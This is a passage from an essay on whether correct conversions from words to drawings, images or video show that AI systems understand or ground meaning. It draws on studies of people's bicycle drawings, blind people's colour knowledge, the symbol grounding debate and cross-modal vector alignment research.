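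A model might also produce a good drawing from memory, since programs that draw houses and animals are common online. *Reasoning or Reciting* (2023) tests for this by asking the model to draw the object upside down or rotated without the programming language's built-in rotation command, so it can't repeat code for an upright house. The model must also add a straight line at the top of the canvas. If the line ends up in the right place after the turn, the model has understood the instruction, and a bad drawing of the house must have another cause.

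"Trained on text alone" also needs some qualification. The training text includes code that draws pictures, so although these models were given no images, they had far more than verbal descriptions to learn from.

The experiment is now hard to repeat with the best models because the leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text. *VGBench* (2024), which tests how well models read and write three kinds of drawing code, already included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both of which accept images. When such a model writes code for an excellent unicorn, nobody can tell how much of that ability came from text and how much from pictures. A fair comparison would need a model of similar size and quality trained without images, and companies have little reason to build one.

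### People and bicycles

People fail drawing tests as well. In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave people an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. She then asked them to pick the correct position for each part from four pictures, so that nobody would fail just because they couldn't draw. She counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle.

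| Group | At least one mistake in the drawing | At least one mistake in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled | 44% | 40% |
| 94 similar people, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling enthusiasts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 16% | 12% |

The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle almost impossible to steer. The hint about function didn't help. Lawson attributes the second group's higher error rate largely to its having more women, who made more mistakes than men in every group.

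People did almost as badly at choosing as at drawing, so most of the mistakes came from missing knowledge. Almost all of them had learned to ride a bicycle, and they certainly knew what the word meant, but a failed drawing was good evidence that they lacked an accurate idea of how the parts connect. A tester who asked only for the drawing couldn't have told this lack of knowledge from clumsy drawing.

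Most people in the last group drew the chain correctly because they could look at a bicycle. Similar people with no bicycle in the room got it wrong far more often, so the last group's drawings are not evidence that they had known where the chain went. An image generator trained on many photographs of bicycles may be in a similar position.

### Knowing about colour without seeing it

*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind and sighted adults make virtually indistinguishable judgements about how similar in meaning words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. By the strictest version of the conversion test, though, people blind from birth shouldn't understand colour words at all, because they can't compare those words with colours.

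Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, looked for the limits of this knowledge. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The table gives the correlation between the two groups' sorting, and a score for how readily sighted people agreed on words for their piles (higher means easier to put into words).

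| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, although it is the easiest of the three to describe. If they had simply remembered what sighted people told them, they would have done best on it. Sighted people put the polar bear, sheep and swan in a white pile and the pig and flamingo in a pink one, but the blind group made no such piles.

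Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. If they know that a robin is a bird, they can infer that it has feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture, which related animals tend to share, but badly for colour, which can differ even between close relatives such as polar bears and grizzlies. When participants sorted animals by colour, the blind participants' piles followed the animals' family tree to some extent (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted participants' piles didn't (0.03).

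A trained model's prior can produce a good guess about the usual case and a bad one about the exception. An exception, such as the colour of a polar bear, is therefore a better test of whether somebody knows the particular fact.

Blind people know more about colour than isolated facts, however. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, describes later work in which blind people made inferences about the colours of new objects from their category alone, much as sighted people did. They could be wrong about the colour of a particular animal and still know how colour works, such as which kinds of thing tend to share a colour.

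The results for size were mixed. When Kim and colleagues averaged the rankings within each group, the blind and sighted groups ordered the animals from smallest to largest in nearly the same way. Individually, blind participants' rankings agreed with a reference ranking by other sighted people 50% of the time, compared with 81% for sighted participants. In an example from *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group ranked bears as larger than cows.

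Blind people can also turn words into drawings and gestures. In *Drawing as a tool for investigating the nature of imagery representations*, 30 people blind from birth and 29 who had lost their sight later drew familiar objects from memory, some of them on a foil that raises the lines so that fingers can follow them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed words by silent gesture. The blind people gestured less often than the sighted people for animals and for objects that they couldn't handle, but just as often for objects that they could. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one. Which words blind people can express in these ways depends on what they have touched, and a wrong or missing gesture for "giraffe" reflects the lack of that experience.

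### Mental pictures, and the newly sighted

People seem able to understand a description without picturing it, though to a sighted person the two may feel the same. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces the idea that thinking requires mental images to Aristotle, and points out that people blind from birth seem to be a counterexample. People with aphantasia are another. They report that they can't form mental images at all, but they can still follow a story or a set of directions. If they read about a clown on a pedestal, they can answer questions about who is on top of what, even if the description produces no picture in their minds. Their lack of images is self-reported, so some of them may have images they don't notice, but an unnoticed image can't be what tells them they have understood.

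In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would, on gaining sight, be able to say which was which by looking. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes modern evidence from five children aged 8 to 17 who had had little or no eyesight before treatment. Afterwards they could tell objects apart by sight, but they couldn't match what they saw to what they had felt.

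These children could feel and see, but they lacked the link between the two senses, so they failed to convert what they knew from one to the other. The study included only five children and tested shapes rather than sentences, but it suggests that people also have to learn the connection between two modalities. The unified models that could learn an altered fact for reading but not for drawing may lack a similar link.

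### Applying this to the three senses of "understand"

If understanding means acting correctly, it means acting correctly at a particular task. Bagel correctly answered 36% of GapEval's reasoning questions in words and 5% as pictures. The definition that came with STUDENT requires only correct answers to questions, so by that definition Bagel understood the 36%, however badly it draws. Someone who wants to make diagrams with Bagel will care about the 5%. The disagreement over whether Bagel understands disappears once the tester says which task "understand" refers to.

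A usable inner representation should serve more than one task, so the best evidence for or against one comes from comparing performance on two tasks. Lawson's participants failed at both drawing and choosing, so they probably had no accurate representation of the chain. A model that answers correctly in words but draws badly probably has a representation that its drawing stage can't use. Success at drawing alone, like OmniGen2's, is weak evidence of anything beyond drawing. The retraining experiments also raise the possibility that a model has separate representations of an apple for reading and drawing, which can disagree. Whether the model knows what an apple looks like would then depend on which representation is tested.

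Failure to turn words into images or motion is weakest as evidence about whether a person means anything by their words. A blind woman who puts flamingos in the wrong colour pile is wrong about flamingos and about colour, and she could not be wrong about them unless her words referred to them. The newly sighted children meant cubes by "cube" before they could pick one out by eye.

This may not extend to language models. Blind people touch things, hear them and move among them, and they talk every day with people who can see. GPT-3.5 had only text. Its drawings show that text contains a great deal of information about shape and arrangement, but a blind person's understanding of "pink" draws on much more than words.

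## Whether a correct conversion shows grounded meaning

GPT-3.5 could write code that drew recognizable objects without ever having received a picture. People who doubt that its words mean anything to it often suggest that pictures would supply what is missing. Set out in steps, the argument from correct pictures to meaning goes like this:

1. A word means something to a system only if the system has connected the word to what it stands for.
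2. Pictures and movement are closer to those things than words are.
3. A system that correctly turns new descriptions into pictures or movement must have made that connection.

So the words of such a system mean something to it, and not only to the people who look at its output.

The argument has a gap because a conversion connects words with pictures, while the conclusion requires a connection between words and things. The only link offered between pictures and things is the claim that pictures are closer to things than words are, but being closer to things is not the same as being connected to them.

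### Words without a world

The argument that meaning requires a connection to things comes mostly from thought experiments about systems that have only symbols. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules for answering Chinese messages. He knows no Chinese and goes only by the shapes of the characters, but his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that he still wouldn't understand the messages, and that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepted this and compared the computer's symbols to those in a book, which have meaning only because people supply it.

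In 1990, Harnad described two people trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The first already speaks English and might succeed with great difficulty, much as codebreakers work out ancient scripts, because she knows the sort of thing people write about. The second has no first language and couldn't begin. Harnad added that the whole of Chinese literature, computer programs included, would help the second person no more than the dictionary. The second case is a fair description of the position of a language model trained only on text.

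In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail when asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch.

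The retelling weakens the story as evidence because the octopus's messages never reveal its ignorance, whereas in the original the castaways could catch it by its mistakes. Only the intuition remains that "coconut" means nothing to an animal that has received only electrical signals. Bender and Koller did accept, though, that a system might learn meaning from text combined with data about the world, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers are trying to communicate. If the cable also carried photographs, the octopus could at least learn which shape goes with "coconut".

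Harnad's remedy starts with two things people can do when they see horses. They can tell two horses apart, which he thinks requires only a copy of the pattern that each horse casts on the eye. They can also recognize a horse as a horse, which requires a filter that keeps the features separating horses from mules and donkeys. The name "horse" then attaches to whatever passes the filter. Once someone has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from them, because a zebra is a horse with stripes. A person who had never seen a zebra could recognize one from that description.

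The zebra example is the best case for the conversion test, because the description is new and the person uses it to find the right animal. Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He admitted that passing wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning, but he thought nobody could hope for better evidence. His test concerns actual horses, however, and requires abilities on a human scale, so a system that draws horses on request has shown much less.

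Some philosophers would base meaning on the speaker's intentions instead of a connection to things. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* starts from the fact that one word can express several concepts, so its meaning on a given occasion depends on what the speaker intends. The paper argues that language models lack the intentions needed to settle which concept a word expresses. "He sat by the bank" could be about a river or a building, and a picture of a river shows which way an image generator took it. But the user who wrote the sentence already meant one or the other. The objection is therefore weaker against systems that draw what people write than against systems that write their own captions.

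David Chalmers argued in 2023 that a being that had never sensed anything could still think, for instance about mathematics. If so, a system's lack of eyes doesn't prove that it has no thoughts. It is less obvious that such a being could think about clowns. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise allow that "and" may get its whole meaning from the inferences people draw with it, without a connection to anything outside language. But a drawing can't test whether a system understands the difference between "and" and "but". It is hard to deny that the meanings of "clown" and "pedestal" require some connection to things, though that connection may not have to involve the senses.

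### Pixels as another code

Searle considered the suggestion that a computer would understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with a camera and moving limbs. He replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know that. He is still matching shapes and understands no more than before, because the camera only gives him more symbols.

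Vision-language models fit this description fairly well, because the language model receives a photograph as the same kind of vectors it uses for words. If the vectors for a photograph of a horse were printed beside the Chinese word for "horse", a person learning Chinese from Harnad's dictionary would have more entries to look up but still nothing to connect the word to a horse.

Taken alone, though, this point would also count against people. The eye sends nerve impulses to the brain, and a man inside the brain sorting them, like the man in Searle's robot, wouldn't know that they came from horses either. A common reply to Searle is that the whole robot would understand, not the man inside it. Whether or not that reply succeeds, receiving the world as a code can't be what separates a machine from a person.

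Pictures are also closer to things than words are, in one sense. When a horse turns round, its photographic image changes according to the geometry of projection, while the word "horse" stays the same. Harnad describes this resemblance as the degree to which one could reverse the process that leads from the object to the image, and he treats it as a fact that doesn't depend on an interpreter. But he also holds that the image in a camera doesn't mean the object in front of it. People can take the image to stand for a horse, and then the meaning comes from them rather than from the accuracy of the image.

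Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why closeness isn't enough by separating five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations in the same system that come from sensing or moving, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The concept that another speaker is using in the conversation |
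| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs in a knowledge base |

Matching words with pictures gives sensorimotor grounding, which connects one representation to another but doesn't explain what connects a picture of a dog to the dog itself. A correct drawing is therefore direct evidence of sensorimotor grounding, but the step-by-step argument requires referential grounding.

One proposal sets two conditions for referential grounding, taken from philosophical theories of how brain states can be about things. A state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. The state must also have survived evolution, learning or training because it carried that information. This history matters because it makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, but a brain cell whose function is to detect edges can become active when there is no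 edge, as in some optical illusions.

By these conditions, a system doesn't need pictures. The people who wrote the training text lived among dogs, so the text indirectly carries information about dogs. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers, which favours internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal record of the board. When they edited this record to switch a piece from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Othello has strict rules, unlike most of what people write about.

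Pictures are not enough to ground meaning either. CLIP learned from photographs, which carry information about the real world, but its training rewarded it only for matching them with their captions. If people had captioned every llama in the collection "alpaca", calling llamas alpacas would have counted as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a model trained this way achieves referential grounding.

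The same reasoning seems to apply to image generators. Their basic training rewards them for predicting the noise added to captioned pictures. Even a generator that trains further on people's judgments learns whether a picture fits a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A drawing of a clown on a pedestal is correct even if no clown has ever stood on one.

A robot told to put the cup on the plate has failed if the cup ends up on the floor, regardless of what anyone thinks of a picture of the scene. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training these models favours internal states that help an action succeed in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that attaching a language model to a robot whose movements another program controls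 doesn't give the model's words any new reference. Movement is therefore better evidence than a picture only if the system has to act in the world. A video generator produces movement without doing so.

Harnad answered an early version of their paper in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, Skywritings. He agrees that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words, and says that someone who had grounded about 1,000 words directly could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But he thinks those 1,000 need a direct connection to things, through the capacity to recognize and handle them. Blind people who learn about colour from sighted people build on words they have grounded in their own experience, which a system trained only on text does not have. He is ready to believe that a very different kind of robot could mean what it said if it were autonomous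 and its abilities matched a person's over a lifetime.

The two sides disagree about whether a long chain through other people can connect a word to a thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, instruments and testimony. Harnad would presumably answer that such knowledge rests on other words the reader has grounded directly. No conversion test can settle this, because both sides agree on what the systems can do. They also agree that pairing words with pictures is not the connection that matters. An image generator has never recognized or handled a clown, so it doesn't meet Harnad's standard either.

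Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 post, objected that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If grounding required only that, a thermostat might have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this fairly easily, because they don't claim that a system with grounded states understands language or has a mind. But most people hope to conclude much more than grounding from a good picture.

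### What new descriptions add

The remaining premise is that a system can't convert new descriptions correctly without the connection. New descriptions do rule out some other explanations. If a system that has never received a picture of a zebra draws one from "a horse with stripes", it can't be retrieving a stored picture. Pairs of sentences that differ in one word make it unlikely that the system's default output happens to fit. After enough successes, a tester can reasonably conclude that the system has connected words with visual features and can recombine them.

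These successes don't show what the words refer to. Harnad mentions an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people might have introduced the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and discovered only later that fool's gold looks similar. The word would have referred to the metal all along, even when people couldn't tell the two apart. If an image generator draws the same small, shiny lump for "gold" and "fool's gold", both drawings could be acceptable, but they wouldn't show whether the system's word "gold" refers to the metal or to anything that looks like it.

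Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more general possibility that a model's internal categories may not match human concepts at all. A category that seems to be for clowns might really be for red noses and ruffled collars. The system would then draw clowns correctly until someone asked for one out of costume. A tester can look for such mismatches with unusual requests, but has to think of those requests first.

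Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also implies that testing a model's behavior can't always show whether it refers to anything. They describe two language models that contain exactly the same numbers. One acquired them through training. The other has never received any data, and its random starting values match by an extraordinary coincidence. The two would behave identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model refers to anything, because the other has no history that could make its answers right or wrong. The same would apply to two image generators.

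If grounding depends on a system's history, no number of correct pictures could establish it without information about the system's past. In practice, systems that produce correct pictures don't arise by chance, so the pictures are excellent evidence that a system has been trained. They don't show whether the training selected for keeping track of things in the world or only of pictures. One could also argue for dropping the requirement about history, because people who study a model's internal states usually want to explain what it does now, and a duplicate that arose by chance would do all the same things.

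### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also compare the vectors inside models directly. Anders Søgaard proposed that AI systems could make progress on grounding by matching a language model's vectors for words with a vision model's vectors for objects. The proposal relies on experimental evidence that the two sets of vectors can have the same geometric layout, as Eichholtz (2023) explains in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*. For example, "horse" would lie near "donkey" and far from "boat" in the language model, and photographs of horses would lie near those of donkeys and far from those of boats in the vision model. Researchers could then match words to objects by lining up the two layouts, much as one can match an unlabelled map to a labelled one by the shape of the coast.

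He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, describe several results suggesting that vision models and language models represent things in similar ways. In 2022 Merullo and colleagues connected a finished vision model to a finished language model by training only a matrix that converts the first model's vectors into the second's. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. A matrix can only rescale and combine the numbers it receives, so the vision model must already have separated, for example, horses from boats in a way that the language model could use. Koh and colleagues later obtained similar results going from text to images.

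In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that the internal representations of language models become more similar to those of large vision models as the language models become more capable. They suggest that separately trained models converge because all their data come from one reality, an explanation they call the Platonic representation hypothesis. Of the evidence from inside models, this finding best supports the argument in steps. If a model trained only on text and one trained only on photographs develop similar representations, the most likely reason is that the text and the photographs are about the same world. But people chose what to write about and what to photograph, so some of the similarity may come from their shared interests.

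He and colleagues investigated what the resemblance depends on. They gave 1,000 photographs to vision models and the photographs' captions to language models. If X holds the vectors from one model and Y those from the other, they looked for the matrix that best predicts Y from X:

Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term discourages large values, which would fit chance patterns in the sample. The alignment score is the average correlation between predicted and actual vectors on examples not used in the fitting. The score was measured again in each direction after the photographs or the captions were altered.

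| Change | Predicting the photograph's vectors from the caption's | Predicting the caption's vectors from the photograph's |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph in greyscale | No fall | No fall |
| Photograph rotated by 15 degrees | No fall | No fall |
| Only the objects, without the background | Fell | Fell |
| Only the background, without the objects | Fell further | Fell further |
| Caption cut to its nouns | No fall | Fell moderately |
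| Caption cut to its nouns and verbs | No fall | Fell moderately |
| Caption's words in scrambled order | No fall | Fell most |

They conclude that the shared code is "truly semantic", since only changes of content did harm, not changes of appearance. The evidence points that way but is weaker than it looks. The vision models in the main experiments learned by comparing altered copies of the same picture. Such training commonly includes changes of colour, which may explain why greyscale did no harm. Deleting the objects also removes far more of the picture than removing its colour does, and the caption still mentions them. We would expect some loss if the vectors contain any information about what is in the picture.

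The results for captions matter more for the test of understanding. A scrambled caption predicted the photograph's vectors no worse than the original did. If the match between caption and photograph depended on who was riding whom, scrambling should have hurt it. When the photograph's vectors were used to predict the caption's, scrambling did more damage than any other change, including deleting everything except the nouns. But a list of nouns doesn't convey who did what either, so the extra damage may come from the strange vectors that a language model produces for garbled text. The shared layout seems to record which things are in a scene much better than it records binding, and image generators have also had trouble with binding.

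He and colleagues also used pairs of generated images for which people had chosen the better picture for a given prompt. The preferred image lined up more closely with the prompt across all pairs of models. They interpret this as sensitivity to fine distinctions of meaning, though people may also prefer a picture because it is better made.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the connection by fitting W on photographs with human-written captions. Neither of the original models contained W. If the language model's vectors were laid out like the vision model's, a connection would be easy to add, but that similarity alone would not connect the word "horse" with anything visible.

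Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, found that a connection between words and images may fail to form even within one model. They gave vision models photographs and images of written words. A simple classifier was trained to name objects from a model's vectors for photographs, then tested on the vectors for written names. They also did the reverse, and corrected the scores for guessing.

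The researchers compared CLIP, which learned from captions, with DINO and MAE, which learned from images alone. Each model had about a billion parameters. In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the network's layers, and recognition of written words from about 60%. The link between photographs and words appeared only in the last tenth. DINO and MAE became good at recognizing both, but the link between them stayed close to chance throughout. These two models are a little like the newly sighted children who could tell shapes apart by eye but couldn't match them to what they had felt.

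A DINO model with 7 billion parameters, which also learned from more images, did develop a measurable link without captions, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis that models converge with scale. It also concerns links inside a single vision model, while Huh and colleagues compared separate models. But it counts against the idea that a model automatically connects words and pictures once it is good at recognizing each.

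Karki and colleagues then tested descriptions such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana". CLIP matched these to pictures better than chance, but its scores were low. It did best on number and worst on direction. Another control compared how well a photograph of a horse matched the words "horse" and "house". In its deepest layers, CLIP favoured "horse". The researchers wanted to rule out the possibility that CLIP had only learned which words occur with which pictures. Their control rules out confusion between similar spellings, but it doesn't rule out that possibility, because "horse" occurs with pictures of horses far more often than "house" does.

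Internal evidence adds most to behavioural evidence when researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. With Othello-GPT, they altered the model's record of the board and its predicted moves changed to match, so the model was using the record. Merullo and colleagues' experiment provides some of the same support, because the language model had to use the converted vectors to write its captions. He and colleagues' scores are correlations, which don't show use, since a model can contain information that it never uses. Intervention experiments can show that a system has a usable inner representation, which correct pictures only suggest. But they can't show what the representation refers to, because the researchers are comparing one set of vectors with another.

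### Pattern matching and knowledge of the world

Much of the public argument about "real understanding" is about how much a system has to know before people should credit it with understanding, rather than about reference. After winning his bet about five difficult pictures, Alexander used it to argue that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, systems move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and when the patterns are as deep as those that humans can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He adds that this isn't quite right, because people still have a kind of mental agency that AI systems largely lack, but he considers that a large difference of degree.

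On this view, a correct conversion is evidence of understanding, and a harder conversion is evidence of deeper understanding. The view explains why failures that critics once thought permanent, such as not being able to draw a horse riding an astronaut, went away as models improved. Its weakness is that Alexander doesn't say how to measure the depth of a pattern. Any failure can therefore be explained by saying the patterns aren't deep enough yet, and it is hard to say what result would count against him.

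Marcus had distinguished matching words to pictures from understanding the world the pictures show, and he applied the distinction to video when a podcaster claimed that OpenAI's generator, Sora, had learned physics. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, he answered that Sora was at best "a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks", and that how the world works is a different matter. A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game, takes a list of objects and their locations, calculates where they will be next and draws the result. In *Sora’s Surreal Physics*, Marcus argues that a model of the world needs stable representations of lasting things and the ability to reason about them, whereas Sora models how images change over time.

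Marcus is more specific than Alexander about what "real understanding" means. By his standard, CLOWNS had something that Sora lacked, because it kept a list of its clown, boat and dock and updated the list as the boat moved. But CLOWNS could do this for only a handful of objects, so keeping such a list can't be all there is to understanding. Marcus also relied partly on failures that later systems overcame, so Sora's specific mistakes are poor evidence about what trained systems can learn.

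The two views may conflict less than Alexander and Marcus suggest. Keeping track of a cat while the camera is turned away could be one of Alexander's deeper patterns, and Marcus would presumably credit a system that did it reliably. They disagree about whether better matching will achieve this without a change of design. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Making one video generator bigger didn't help it keep track of events off camera, but another scored better on filmed physical events when given slots to hold a forecast of the scene. That supports Marcus's point that something has to store the state of the scene. But the model learned to fill the slots through training, without hand-written rules for dominoes or balls.

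Alexander's argument is stronger for pictures that only have to match a sentence. But Marcus's distinction is still necessary when a film has to show what would happen. Seedance 2.5, for example, left a peeled orange floating.

In a 2024 essay, Raphaël Millière asked whether video generators such as Sora simulate the world, and concluded that their behaviour alone can't answer the question. A system could produce a film of a falling cup by working out where the cup will be or by imitating other films of falling cups, and an inaccurate film doesn't prove that the system has no representation of objects.

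An experiment like the one on Othello-GPT would be more informative. Researchers could look inside a video generator for a state that records where the cat is while the camera is turned away, change it from "on the floor" to "on the bed", and let the camera turn back. If the cat appeared on the bed and the rest of the room was unchanged, the generator would have been using a record of the cat and not only continuing the last images. Failing to find such a state would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed it.
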